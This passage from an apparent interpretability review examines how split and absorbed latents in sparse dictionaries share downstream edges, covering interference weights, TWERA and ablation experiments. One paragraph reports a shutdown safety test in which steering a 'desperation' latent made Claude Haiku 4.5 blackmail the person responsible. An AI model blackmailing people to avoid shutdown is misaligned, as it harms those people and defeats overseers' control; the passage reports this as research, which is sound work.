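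The formula can also fail to match split latents, because it sets the similarity of two units to zero if they never appear in the graph of the same prompt. Two siblings that divide a parent's inputs cleanly could have identical edges and still have a similarity of zero, because one fires on prompts about Dallas and the other on prompts about Oakland. The clustering step could group them only through other units that resemble both.

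*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model groups latents based on their written descriptions. GPT-5 mini first groups the 50 most influential latents, then assigns the others in batches of 50, and finally refines the groups. Its instructions are to separate latents that represent a concept from those that promote it and those that suppress it, which should prevent the worst cancellations, and to leave weak or isolated latents ungrouped. It may therefore leave out a child that has only a small share of its parent's edges.

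On two-hop questions about capitals, the procedure found a group for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas example) on 97 of 100 prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also reports that its groups are as interpretable as human ones by automated measures. Neither result shows whether the members of a group have matching edges. But grouping latents by their descriptions would allow a fairer test than hand-made supernodes, because it doesn't use the edges in the graph. Researchers could form the groups first and then measure how well the edges agree. This wouldn't work for latents described as "say Austin", since that description already describes an output edge.

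Another method groups latents by their behaviour on additional prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs the latents of one graph on a small set of probe prompts and records where each fires most strongly. Latents that consistently peak on "Texas" become the Texas supernode. To test the groups, the researchers suppress the latents for one entity, amplify those for another and check whether the answer changes to match. A 2026 version of the paper reports 45,596 such swaps on Gemma-2-2B, with the predicted effect in all four factual domains tested. As with the "Group" supernode, one or two strong members could produce a whole group's effect. Swapping the members one at a time would show whether each contributes to the edge.

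*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post about the method, also reports that clusters based on geometry were tighter than the behavioural groups but less coherent in what their members did. Grouping latents by the similarity of their vectors can therefore put latents with different roles together. The post also compares pairs of prompts with the same structure but different entities, such as two cities. About 64% of latents transferred from one prompt to the other, and the overlap was 80% to 92% in early layers and lower in late layers. Late latents are the most likely to promote particular output tokens, so siblings that promote the same token may never appear in the same graph. Comparing their edges therefore requires many prompts.

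## Downstream connections measured over a whole corpus

To compare siblings that fire on different inputs, researchers need a measure that covers a whole corpus. Virtual weights are an unreliable measure because a latent's largest ones often include connections that have no effect on real text.

### Why large virtual weights can be meaningless

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a dictionary has latents, so the latents' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the connections between latents therefore also overlap. A decoder vector that lines up with the encoder vectors of its proper targets will also partly line up with those of unrelated latents, and these accidental connections are the interference weights.

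Suppose a decoder vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions is compared with ten million encoder vectors that point in random directions, all of length 1. As a rough estimate, the largest virtual weight would be about 0.19 by chance. In the earlier example with three punctuation marks, the parent's edge to the comma-specific target was 0.229, so a real edge of that size would be only slightly larger than the largest chance weight.

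Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer model. They computed all the virtual weights of 1,000 latents from their addition graphs, then checked on about 150 million tokens whether the two latents joined by each weight were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together in the sample. They call this suggestive, not conclusive, because the sample may have missed tokens on which both latents are active.

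Splitting weakens this check. The largest CLT for that model has 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, so the average latent fires about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. If it split into ten equally common children, each would fire about 130 times. An edge active on 1% of one child's firings would have about a one-in-four chance of never appearing in the sample.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an interference weight whose harm they could measure. They trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Their definition of an interference weight is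 therefore broader and also includes weights with harmful effects.

A size cut-off can't separate real weights from interference. Olah and colleagues note that the two overlap in size for the base64 latent of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Small differences between the output weights of base64 siblings may therefore be noise, although the tokeniser provides a separate explanation for the digit latent's low weights on digits.

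### Weighting connections by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference by taking into account how active the source is when the target fires. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V_{st}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the corpus, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is thus the average attribution along the direct route, counting only tokens where the target fires. Weak activations often have several unrelated meanings, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version in which tokens count for more if the target fires strongly on them. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

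$$V_{st}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

If two latents never fire together, both measures are zero, however large the virtual weight. Neither measure includes routes through attention heads.

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 tokens contains 50 commas, 40 full stops and 10 question marks. A comma latent and a question-mark latent have the same decoder vector, so they have the same virtual weight to every target. Each fires at strength 1 on its own mark. A later "space" latent fires at strength 1 on all 100 marks. An "answer follows" latent also needs a question word earlier in the sentence, so it fires at strength 1 on the question marks only. A latent for Hebrew text fires elsewhere in the corpus but never on punctuation.

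| Source | Target | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Space | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Comma | Answer follows | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comma | Hebrew | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Question mark | Space | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Question mark | Answer follows | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Question mark | Hebrew | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the edges to the Hebrew latent, which had the largest virtual weights, but they also affect the comparison between siblings. The two latents have identical edges to the space latent, but the comma latent's TWERA is five times as high because commas are five times as common. The full-stop latent would have a TWERA of 0.4, and the three values add up to 1, the TWERA a single punctuation latent would have had. Judged by TWERA alone, an edge that each finer latent repeats in full therefore looks as if it had been divided among them.

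TWERA also changes the order of a latent's targets. For the question-mark latent, the answer latent scores ten times as high as the space latent, although the virtual weights are equal, because TWERA divides by the target's average activation. This gives relatively higher scores to targets that fire only in the source's own context. ERA doesn't divide by the target's average activation, and gives both edges 0.01. Sorting a latent's targets by TWERA therefore tends to put its specialised edges above the edges it shares with its siblings.

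The comma latent has no edge to the answer latent by either measure. Only the question-mark latent uses that edge on this corpus, so the edge can fairly be called specialised in use. But the two latents write exactly the same vector into the residual stream. TWERA can't distinguish siblings that write different vectors from siblings that write the same vector in different contexts, so the virtual weights are needed as well.

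### How far to trust the correction

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a latent that promotes the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these unrelated latents and kept the most sensible ones, such as a latent for the sport Ultimate frisbee. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also ranked near the top, so TWERA does more than filter out interference.

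Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that this makes the results sensitive to the choice of corpus. Their method keeps only virtual weights that are statistical outliers, then runs the candidate tokens through the model to check that they activate the latent. It needs no corpus, but it works only for latents that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. It would be of little use for siblings like the many "P" latents, which fire on the same letter in different contexts.

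The tiny language model provides a better check, because Turner and colleagues could measure how removing a virtual weight changes the model's loss. They also estimated each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities, and report that ERA and TWERA are quite similar to this measure. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4.

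That is good evidence for the top of a ranking by effectiveness, at least in a one-layer model. Further down, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. About 48% of a random sample of weights helped on average, though for many the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So there may be no natural cut-off for counting a parent's edges and comparing the total with its children's.

A more serious problem with co-activation is that it can hide inhibition. Suppose other sources supply 3 to a target and an inhibitory source supplies −4. The target stays silent, so the product of the two activations is zero and so is TWERA, although the target would have fired without the inhibition. The more reliably a latent silences its target, the weaker that edge appears in TWERA. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents.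 They found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

This could distort a comparison of siblings. In the worked example, the comma child pushed one target up and the full-stop child pushed it down by the same amount. If the full-stop child always keeps the target inactive, TWERA will include the comma child's edge and omit the full-stop child's, so only the comma child will appear to be connected to the target.

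Turner and colleagues handle inhibition better by recalculating what the target's activation would be without the weight. If the target has activation $f$ and input $f_{pre}$ before the threshold, and the edge supplies $a_s w$, the weight's effect on the target is

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{pre} - a_s w).$$

With the numbers above and a threshold of zero, this gives 0 − 3 = −3. In their model, the method helped explain a latent that fires strongly only on newlines in code. Attention supplies similar input on newlines and on other whitespace, but negative weights from the other whitespace tokens suppress the latent there. The method takes more computation because the effect no longer equals a fixed weight times an average, and Turner and colleagues don't expect their measures to scale well to frontier models.

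### Arithmetic latents that share a target

Another way to avoid interference is to study only the latents that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model, and most of the virtual weights between them make sense. The source and the target don't have to fire on the same sum, so this method can retain inhibitory edges that TWERA would hide.

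Some of these latents work like entries in an addition table. One fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and another when the final digits are 7 and 8. Both feed latents for saying a number that ends in 5. Five pairs of final digits give a 5 (0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8), and only one pair can be present in a given problem. Each pair's latent therefore has to activate the output latents without help from the others, which suggests a repeated edge, although Ameisen and colleagues don't report whether the strengths match.

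But splitting need not be the reason for having separate latents here. Before the threshold, a latent's input is a constant plus one contribution from each number. If $h(x,y)$ is the input for final digits $x$ and $y$, then

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9).$$

A latent that fires on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also fire on 6 + 8, whose sum ends in 4, or 7 + 9, whose sum ends in 6. No single latent can recognise all sums that end in 5 directly from the two numbers, so the more specific latents are needed as an intermediate step. These specific latents are good evidence that specific sources can share a target, but not that the sources were ever one coarse latent.

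A shared target also explains one of Ameisen and colleagues' labelling mistakes. They thought a latent for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed. They report a similar many-to-one pattern outside arithmetic, where latents for specific categories of harm feed more general "harmful request" latents.

### Two latents for "green"

The arithmetic latents fire on different inputs and share a target. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes the opposite case, in which latents that look alike have different targets. Its example is a prompt that asks a model for a one-word answer to "What is the color of grass?" Two CLT latents that fire on the same token of this prompt both seem to represent green. In the corpus, they activate most strongly on similar texts, mostly code that mentions the colour, and nearly all of the output tokens they promote are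 related to green. They are also in similar middle layers.

Inhibiting one of these latents changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. Sorting the downstream latents by TWERA suggested why. The first latent feeds latents for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feeds latents for hexadecimal colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code.

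They then used the list of downstream latents to predict that, if the first of these really is a hex-code latent, inhibiting it should change the answer to a question about hex codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue). This is more convincing than the original observation because they chose the prompt after seeing the connections. They don't report what inhibiting the colour-naming latent does to the hex question, so both latents may affect the answer.

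An all-or-nothing change of answer can also exaggerate the difference between two latents. Suppose "Green" leads "Red" by 5 points, with the colour-naming latent contributing 3 of them and the hex-code latent 2. Reversing the sign of an activation removes twice its contribution, so reversing the colour-naming latent cuts the lead by 6 points and flips the answer, while reversing the hex-code latent cuts it by 4 and doesn't. Yet both latents have an edge to "Green", and one edge is only moderately stronger than the other. Publishing the change in the tokens' scores as well as the final answer would rule out this exaggeration.

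The difference between the two TWERA lists could also come partly from when the latents fire. A latent that is mostly active in stylesheets will score highly on hex-code targets even if its decoder vector is similar to the colour-naming latent's. The interventions still suggest that the latents write different things, because inhibiting either latent should have similar effects if they have the same decoder vector and similar activations on the same token. Comparing the two latents' virtual weights directly would be a stronger test.

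Despite these reservations, the case is a useful contrast to the "digital" latents in the acronym graph, which seemed interchangeable on a prompt where only the letter D mattered. Here, asking about grass and then about hex codes distinguished two latents that standard descriptions could not.

### Ranking look-alike latents

To see whether the pattern generalises, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents with similar descriptions. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that latent, and varied the information it received.

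One group concerned the colour of a sapphire. All three candidates seemed related to blue, but the downstream latents and a closer look at the examples suggested that one represents blue, another represents the red-green-blue triple used in colour codes, and the third represents colour in general. Only inhibiting the blue latent changed the answer, from "blue" to "red". The candidates differ in generality as well as in context, so they aren't all plausible siblings.

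The score is the normalised rank of the correct latent,

$$\frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

which is 0 if Opus always puts the correct latent first and 0.5 on average if it guesses. The researchers put the correct latent in each position of the list twice, so that its position couldn't help.

| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
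| Top examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the top examples alone, Opus does little better than guessing. Adding the output tokens barely helps, while adding the downstream latents instead helps more, lowering the score by 0.076. Some of what determines a latent's effect is therefore visible in its connections to later latents but not in its direct connections to output tokens. The comparisons across widths relied mainly on output tokens, so they may have missed differences between siblings that promote the same tokens but have different edges to later latents.

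The improvement is modest, however. With four candidates, going from 0.446 to 0.355 moves the correct latent up by about a quarter of a place. Ten groups is also a very small sample. If Opus ranked the candidates in each group at random, the average score would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.12, which is more than the gain from adding downstream latents. Ranking the same group several times doesn't remove this noise, because it comes from differences between groups. Comparing conditions on the same groups removes some of it. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

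The selection of the groups is a bigger problem for estimating how often siblings' edges differ. If several latents in a group each had the same edge to the answer, inhibiting any one of them might change the answer. If they divided one edge among themselves, inhibiting only one might not change it. In both cases the group would fail the requirement that exactly one latent steers the model, so the test includes only groups whose latents differ in effect and can't show how common such groups are.

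The researchers also used downstream connections to compare several latents related to "desperation" in a safety test. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One of the desperation latents connected to downstream latents that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about discussing it. Only the first made the model blackmail the person when strengthened.

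The study is the best direct evidence so far that similar latents can have specialised edges, but nobody has shown that any of these latents split from a single coarser one. The researchers grouped them by their descriptions within one dictionary and did not look for a corresponding latent in a smaller dictionary. A smaller CLT for the same model might contain a single "green" latent with edges to both hex codes and colour names. It might equally contain only the colour-naming latent, in which case the hex-code latent would be an addition to the larger dictionary and not a product of splitting.

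## Ablation experiments on split and absorbed latents

Inhibiting the two "green" latents one at a time revealed a difference that their descriptions had hidden. If researchers did the same to every child of one parent, first singly and then together, they could tell repeated, divided and specialised edges apart. Switching off a latent in this way is known as ablation. In the notation of *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating a set of latents $S$ replaces the residual stream $h$ with

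$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The later layers then run as usual on $\tilde h$.

### What each pattern predicts

Suppose a punctuation latent in a narrow dictionary adds 1.0 to the input of a later latent that promotes a space, and half of all punctuation marks are commas. If the punctuation latent splits into finer latents that each keep the full connection, ablating the comma latent removes 1.0 on commas and nothing on other marks. If two latents that always fire together instead replace it and each carry half the connection, ablating one of them removes 0.5 on every mark. Averaged over all punctuation marks, both ablations remove 0.5.

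Whether the edges are repeated or divided, the average loss is 0.5 and ablating the whole family removes 1.0 on every mark, so neither measurement can distinguish the two cases. Researchers have to check how the loss varies between kinds of input.

When child latents have specialised edges, ablating each child reduces the input to different downstream targets. For example, ablating the comma child might weaken a latent that promotes "but", while ablating the question-mark child might weaken one for "an answer follows". An experiment that records only one target would not show this difference.

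If siblings never fire together, ablating the whole family on a given input is the same as ablating the one active child. Joint ablation adds information only when several siblings are active at once, and then thresholds complicate the comparison. Suppose two latents each contribute 0.5 to a target with a threshold of 0.6. Ablating either one reduces the target's activation from 1.0 to 0, so each appears responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the joint effect. Recording only the model's answer can instead miss both effects, as could happen in the test of look-alike latents. Measuring the target's input before the threshold avoids both problems, because direct contributions to it add up.

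### How absorption moves an edge

Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced it with four orthogonal artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one feature (the specific one) fire only when another (the general one) did, just as a token can be the word "short" only if it starts with S. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the decoder vector of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of both features.

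Their proof describes the takeover with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for whatever else is peculiar to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The encoder and decoder vectors are

$$e_{gen} = g - \delta s, \quad d_{gen} = g, \qquad e_{spec} = s, \quad d_{spec} = s + \delta g.$$

On the word "sand", the activation vector is $g$, so the general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent is silent. On "short", it is $g + s$. The general latent then fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1, which gives the reconstruction

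$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but total activation on "short" is $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on activation pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

The same formulas show what happens to the edges. Suppose a later latent promotes the answer "S" and reads only $g$, with a weight of 1.

| $\delta$ | From the general latent on "sand" | From the general latent on "short" | From the specific latent on "short" |
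|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first only the general latent has the edge. Halfway through, the two latents divide it on "short", and at the end each has a full copy that it uses on different words. The total never changes, and neither does the general latent's virtual weight, so its weights don't show that its edge has stopped working on "short". Ablation does show this, because removing the general latent at that point has no effect on that word. Jin and colleagues treat complete splitting and full absorption as the same case of their takeover parameter, which fits the last row.

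Real features vary in strength, which can leave absorption incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the specific latent fired at 1.27 on an input with both features at strength 1, and the general latent still fired at 0.22. If the specific latent's decoder vector has length 1 and contains only these two feature directions, it supplied about 0.78 of the general direction on that input, so the two latents divided the edge roughly 78 to 22. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the general latent did not fire and the specific latent supplied all of the general direction.

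In another experiment, the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent supplied about two-thirds of the general direction and the specific latent supplied the rest. By the same calculation, the specific latent also added about 0.3 of the general direction when the general feature was absent. As with hedging, this gives a latent an edge that is unjustified on some of its inputs.

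A specific latent can also take over from two general ones at once. In the toy model of *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), an SAE can represent two yes-or-no properties with two latents, or with three mutually exclusive ones for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent solution always has fewer active latents on average. If each property holds independently on half of the inputs, the average falls from 1 to 0.75. The "both" latent inherits two sets of edges, as the "blue square" latent did, so ablating it would weaken otherwise unrelated targets.

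### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in real dictionaries. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", to which the right answer is "D". They measured an ablation's effect by how much it lowered the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the other letters. Their main dictionaries were the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier whose weights give a direction in the residual stream for a feature such as "starts with S".

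Some of the results are ordinary splitting. In one layer 0 SAE, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. A classifier that uses both latents recognises words beginning with L clearly better than a classifier that uses only one. Both latents should have an edge to the answer "L", since the correct answer is a capital letter whether the word begins with l or L. The classifier doesn't test this, because it only measures when the latents fire.

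The detailed ablation evidence concerns the word "short". A layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active per token, has a latent that fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Ablating it lowers the score for "S" by more than 6, while the effect of ablating any other latent is well below 0.5. The "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the general latent fires on other words that begin with S, so it adds about as much of that direction to the residual stream.

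Chanin and colleagues then removed the probe direction from the "short" latent's decoder vector and repeated the ablation, which now switched off only the rest of the latent's contribution. The large effect disappeared. This is the most direct experimental evidence for the algebra of shared and specific parts. The edge to "S" comes from the part of the decoder vector that the "short" latent shares with the general latent, although this part is only about 1.4% of the vector's squared length.

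The remaining 98.6% may still have edges of its own, for example to latents that use the meaning of "short", but an experiment that scores only letters wouldn't detect them. The result therefore establishes one repeated edge, but not how many specialised edges the latent has.

It also shows that decoder cosine can fail badly as a test for children. If the two latents share only the probe direction, the cosine between their decoder vectors is about 0.07, far below the cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to define families. Yet the "short" latent has taken over the general latent's edge on this word.

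### How often absorption happens

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first identified the latent or group of split latents that best detects each letter. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents, and estimated the ablation effect of each latent that was active. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

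This rate was higher in the wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token, with no obvious trend across layers. Absorption also appeared in every other SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. If most of these cases resemble "short", widening a dictionary adds copies of the general latent's edge and reduces the number of words on which the original edge is used.

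The rule requires one latent to lead by 1.0, so it misses divided edges. If two latents each lowered the score by 3 on some word, the word wouldn't count. It also wouldn't count if the general latent still fired weakly. The measured rate therefore probably underestimates absorption, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't show how often latents divide an edge instead of one taking it over completely.

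In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the main latent for a word's true first letter and set the main latent for another letter to its usual activation. This changed the model's answer more reliably with the narrower SAEs than with the wider ones. Even in the best cases, some words switched completely to the new letter and others were unaffected. We'd expect the intervention to be less reliable in wider SAEs if their main latents cover fewer words, because another latent still supplies the true letter on the rest. But the main latents of the wider SAEs were also worse at recognising letters overall, so absorption may not be the only reason.

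Narrower latents can also replace a coarse latent entirely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a small dictionary with one latent that is active for words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In larger dictionaries, no latent covers the whole group, so the feature "a" seems to have disappeared, although its direction remains in the decoder vectors of the narrower latents. The directions for these closely related prefixes can have a correlation near zero or below. If the narrower latents share the "a" direction but still point away from each other, the rest of their directions must contain opposing parts. Their edges to later latents that read those parts would have opposite signs, while their edges to the letter A could all be positive.

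### One binary attribute, ten latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a case of splitting without such recognisable subgroups. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier study had found that certain attention heads copy this name to the output, avoiding the repeated name partly by using its position. Position is a binary attribute here because the name to be copied comes either first or second in the opening clause.

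One vector for each of the two positions is enough to control this information. Makelov and colleagues computed these vectors by averaging activations over labelled prompts. They then compared two edits: subtracting one vector and adding the other, and inserting the activations from a real prompt with the other order. The model made the same prediction under both edits more than 80% of the time.

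The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the same activations used many more latents. In the queries of one copying head, position was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with the same position, and the sets barely overlapped. They found no clear meaning in these latents. Latents from SAEs trained with different random seeds and prompts resembled each other more than chance would predict, so the split wasn't just overfitting.

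This would be a clean example of a repeated edge if each latent covered its own prompts and they all gave the head information about which name to avoid. The interventions only partly support this. For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues removed and added up to two, four or six latents, chosen to bring the activations as close as possible to those of a prompt with the other position. They could change the position this way, much more successfully than with an SAE whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values, so the latents do carry position information that the model uses.

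However, these edits needed more than the single swap that was enough with the averaged vectors. If exactly one position latent were active on each prompt and held all the information, swapping it for another should also have been enough. Some prompts may therefore have several latents that divide the edge, or the position latents may also contain other information that the extra changes had to repair. The edits can't distinguish between these explanations because each one changed several latents at once. Ablating the ten latents one at a time, first on their own prompts and then on their siblings' prompts, would distinguish between them.

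A toy model in the same study suggests what the rest of these decoder vectors may contain. Its data form two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, each pointing at a randomly drawn data point, achieves a lower training loss than the natural dictionary of two latents, one for each cloud, at every sparsity penalty Makelov and colleagues tried.

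The noise in each data point has a typical length of 10, so these latents have an average cosine of only about 0.2 with the direction that identifies their cloud. Two latents for the same cloud have an average cosine of about 0.04. Both have an edge to any target that reads $\mu$, but most of each decoder vector is noise. Someone comparing their virtual weights might call the many differences specialised edges, although the latents don't correspond to any real subgroups of the data. If the position latents are like this, it is unsurprising that they lack a clear meaning.

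### Ablating sets of latents

More recent work often ablates latents in groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports joint ablations of latents selected for their role in tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. The researchers compared each result with ablations of random sets of the same size and similar activity. These results are convincing evidence that the selected sets matter for the tasks, but they don't show how the effect is divided among the latents in a set. The latents in a set also may not be siblings, since the researchers chose them by task.

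*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes removing a pair of latents and, separately, a family of 194 from a model trained on neutrino detector data. Removing the pair changed the error in the model's estimate of direction by 0.033 degrees, and removing the family changed it by 0.020 degrees. If the pair had little effect because many related latents divided the same edge, removing the family should have had a much larger effect. The result makes that explanation unlikely in this case, though a neutrino model is weak evidence about language models.

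Comparing a parent with its child would require ablating latents from two dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) provides a test that could be adapted for this. The researchers ablate a latent in one SAE for an image model, then its closest match in another SAE, and divide the squared difference between the two effects by the squared size of the first. If the second effect has the same direction but half the size, the result is exactly 0.25, which just passes their test. The test would therefore accept a child that carries only half of its parent's edge as a match. If three children shared the edge equally, each would score 0.44 and fail.

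Rare children pose the opposite problem, because their ablation effects can look unlike the parent's even when their edges match. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers act as a fixed linear map, the similarity between two latents' ablation effects over a corpus equals their activation overlap times the cosine between the directions in which they change the output. The question-mark child in the earlier example had an overlap of 0.32 with its parent, so even if it repeats all of the parent's edges, the similarity of their ablation effects is only 0.32. Dividing by the overlap recovers the cosine, which is 1 in this case.

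### Reconstruction error

Before ablating anything, Chanin and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the model's output. This is sensible for studying one SAE, but it can distort a comparison between two.

In the worked example with three equally common punctuation marks, the parent supplied 0.2 to a comma-specific target on every mark, while the comma child supplied 0.6 on commas. With the error added back, the target receives the full 0.6 on commas under either dictionary. Ablating the parent removes 0.2 and leaves 0.4 in the error, whereas ablating the child removes all 0.6. The edge therefore seems three times as strong after the split, although the model hasn't changed. Ablating the parent also lowers the target's input by 0.2 on full stops, where it should have received nothing.

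Large joint ablations also need suitable controls, because removing a family of common latents could do a lot of damage simply by removing a large part of the activation vector. In the neutrino study, a few of the random control sets contained very active latents, and removing them destroyed much of the reconstruction. This made the average effect of the controls much larger than the median.

### The choice of intervention

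Researchers can switch off a latent by setting it to zero or to its average activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that the second method also changes the model's output at positions where the latent was inactive. This matters for split latents. Suppose the question-mark child fires at strength 1 on a tenth of punctuation marks, and a researcher replaces its activation with its average over all marks, 0.1. A target that it feeds with a weight of 1 loses 0.9 on question marks but gains 0.1 on every other mark. The average effect on the target's input is zero, and the child seems to influence the target on marks where its siblings fire, as it would if they divided an edge.

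Steering requires choosing how high to set a latent's activation. The "short" latent has about a fifth of the general latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction but fires about five times as strongly. If researchers set both latents to the same activation, the "short" latent's edge to "S" would look about a fifth as strong as the general latent's. At their natural activations, the two edges are about equally strong. Ablation avoids this choice because it "has no strength to tune", which is the reason given in the image-model study for preferring it.

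Steering can also miss an inhibitory edge. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small test model in which a latent pointed in almost the opposite direction to the feature it matched. When the researchers steered it in the wrong direction, the output was already at its minimum of zero, so the measured effect was 0.0. A full-stop child that suppresses a target would give the same false result if researchers strengthened it on inputs where the target was already inactive. Ablating the child on inputs where it normally suppresses the target would reveal the edge.

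The choice of outcome also matters, because effects on a model's loss don't always add up. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divided each latent's contribution into a part along the main direction of variation in the activations and a part at right angles to it, then removed the parts separately and together. It did this for the 50 most influential latents in each of nine models. The separate effects on loss added up to 12% less than the joint effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 9% more in Pythia-1.4B. If even two parts of one latent don't have additive effects on loss, a gap of this size between the sum of siblings' individual effects and their joint effect isn't evidence about how they share edges.

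### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can compensate for an ablation, which masks its effect. In the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, for example, backup heads take over copying the name when researchers switch off the main ones. Suppose a single child supplies an edge, and a backup mechanism makes up for most of the loss when that child is ablated. The output barely changes, so the child seems unimportant. If ablating the whole family also disables the backup, the output changes a lot. Researchers would then see a small effect for each child and a large one for the family, as they would if the children divided the edge.

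An ablation can also come too late in the model to have much effect. In Gemma-2-2B, attention copies a word's first letter to the position of the answer at around layer 18. After that, ablating latents at the word itself has little effect, so Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only in layers 0 to 17. A parent and child from SAEs at different layers could therefore have very different ablation effects even if they wrote the same vector. Using SAEs from the same layer avoids this problem. Measuring the target's input soon after that layer also leaves fewer layers in between that could compensate for the ablation.

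## Dictionaries trained on downstream effects or on parameters

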